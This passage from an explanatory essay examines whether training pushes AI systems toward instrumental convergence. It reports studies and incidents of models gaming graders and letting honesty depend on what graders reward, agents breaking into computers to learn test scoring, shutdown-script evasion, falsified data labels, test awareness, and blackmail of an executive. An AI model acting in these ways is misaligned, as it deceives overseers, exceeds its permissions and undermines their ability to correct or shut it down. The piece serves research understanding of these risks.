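This behavior is closer to Omohundro's prediction than anything in the shutdown tests. Knowing how a test is scored helps with almost any test, and the agents broke into other people's computers to find out. The exercise was about hacking, as it was when Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer, so the agents may not have known clearly where it ended. Unclear boundaries would explain why they felt free to attack, but not why they were so interested in the scoring. That interest could have come from means-end reasoning or from training that rewarded attention to scoring.

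### Whether training teaches models to follow the grader

During reinforcement learning, a grader (usually another program) scores each of a model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether OpenAI's o3 came to care more about the grader's preferences during this training than about those of its users or developers.

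They took versions of o3 from several stages of one training run and made two copies of each. One copy studied invented documents implying that graders preferred one programming style and users preferred another. The other studied documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy then used the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy used it in 30%, the 50-point gap would measure how far the model sided with the grader. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap.

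The gap grew during training, but it stayed small when the documents set users against developers instead. The late version's honesty also came to depend on what it believed graders rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

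To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. However, the o3 versions had no safety training, and the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

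### Convergence without planning

Training could make AI systems behave as instrumental convergence predicts without any system working out that resources or survival would help it. Evolution led squirrels to bury nuts in much the same way. Squirrels that buried nuts survived and had young, so the behaviour spread without any squirrel working out that winter was coming.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out the general principle that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, though how common the pattern was at the start also matters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the o3 experiment, applies similar reasoning to graders. Tracking what the grader will reward earns a high reward under almost any reward function, so training should tend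 to encourage it. Bostrom similarly argued that resources are useful for almost any final goal.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work in many tasks, such as seeking reward.

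A simplified example shows why. Suppose a habit starts out in one answer in a thousand, and each round of training in which it helps multiplies its odds by 1.01. After n such rounds, the odds are:

starting odds × 1.01ⁿ

Developers have 1,000 rounds to divide equally among different kinds of task. A general habit, such as working out what the grader rewards, helps with all of them, unlike a local trick such as a shortcut for one type of puzzle.

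| Kinds of task | Rounds in which the local trick helps | Local trick after training | General habit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.27% | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.11% | 95% |

With one kind of task, the local trick and the general habit do equally well. With a hundred kinds, the local trick hardly spreads, because each kind gets only ten rounds, while the general habit benefits from all 1,000. This assumes that a habit learned on one task carries over fully to the others, but real habits may not.

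Equations of this type can predict real training quite well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one borrowed from population genetics. Its developers set one constant using a single training run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.79, where 1 would be perfect.

The same process could produce resistance to shutdown. Few training tasks threaten a model with shutdown, so training can rarely reward survival itself. But many tasks contain obstacles, such as a missing file or a program that crashes, and a model that gets round them gets more reward. It might then treat a shutdown script as another obstacle. Palisade suggested this explanation for its own results, since developers often reward models in maths and coding mainly for reaching the right answer.

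A model that gets around obstacles out of habit would behave differently from one that plans. The chess robot plans, so it protects itself only when doing so wins more games, and it would let a better player replace it. A model with the habit might get around obstacles even when it gained nothing. But a planner could work out that it should resist a kind of shutdown it had never met, whereas a habit might not extend that far. Developers could weaken a habit by changing what they reward, for example by not rewarding work done after an order to stop, but the same change might teach a planner to obey only while someone is grading its work.

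Varied training also favours good habits that help with many tasks, such as checking arithmetic and reading instructions carefully. So the framework doesn't predict that training will make AIs greedy. A habit of gathering resources would spread only if it raised the reward in many tasks and developers failed to penalise it. Taking spare computing time might meet both conditions, but harming people to get it probably wouldn't, because AIs would seldom have the opportunity in training and developers would penalise the harm if they noticed it.

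### Newer models and larger stakes

Some recent models misbehave much less in tests than earlier ones. *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo Research's summary of its work for AI companies, reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned in 41–51% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days with the model, and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also misbehaved less than its predecessors, but it was more aware of being tested. In one case it wrote "hello evaluators" in reasoning that was supposed to be private.

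*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems probably will, and that some will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's tests support the first claim and make the second more plausible. They provide very little evidence for the third, because a model that evades a shutdown script to finish maths problems harms nobody.

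No test has come close to giving a model the power to decide whether to spare humanity. The models had an inbox, some files or a network to work with, and they depended on people for their electricity. An AI deciding whether to let sunlight reach Earth would not depend on people in this way. A model that blackmails an executive to finish its task might still care enough about people to spare them, and one that never misbehaves in a test might only be waiting until it no longer needs them.
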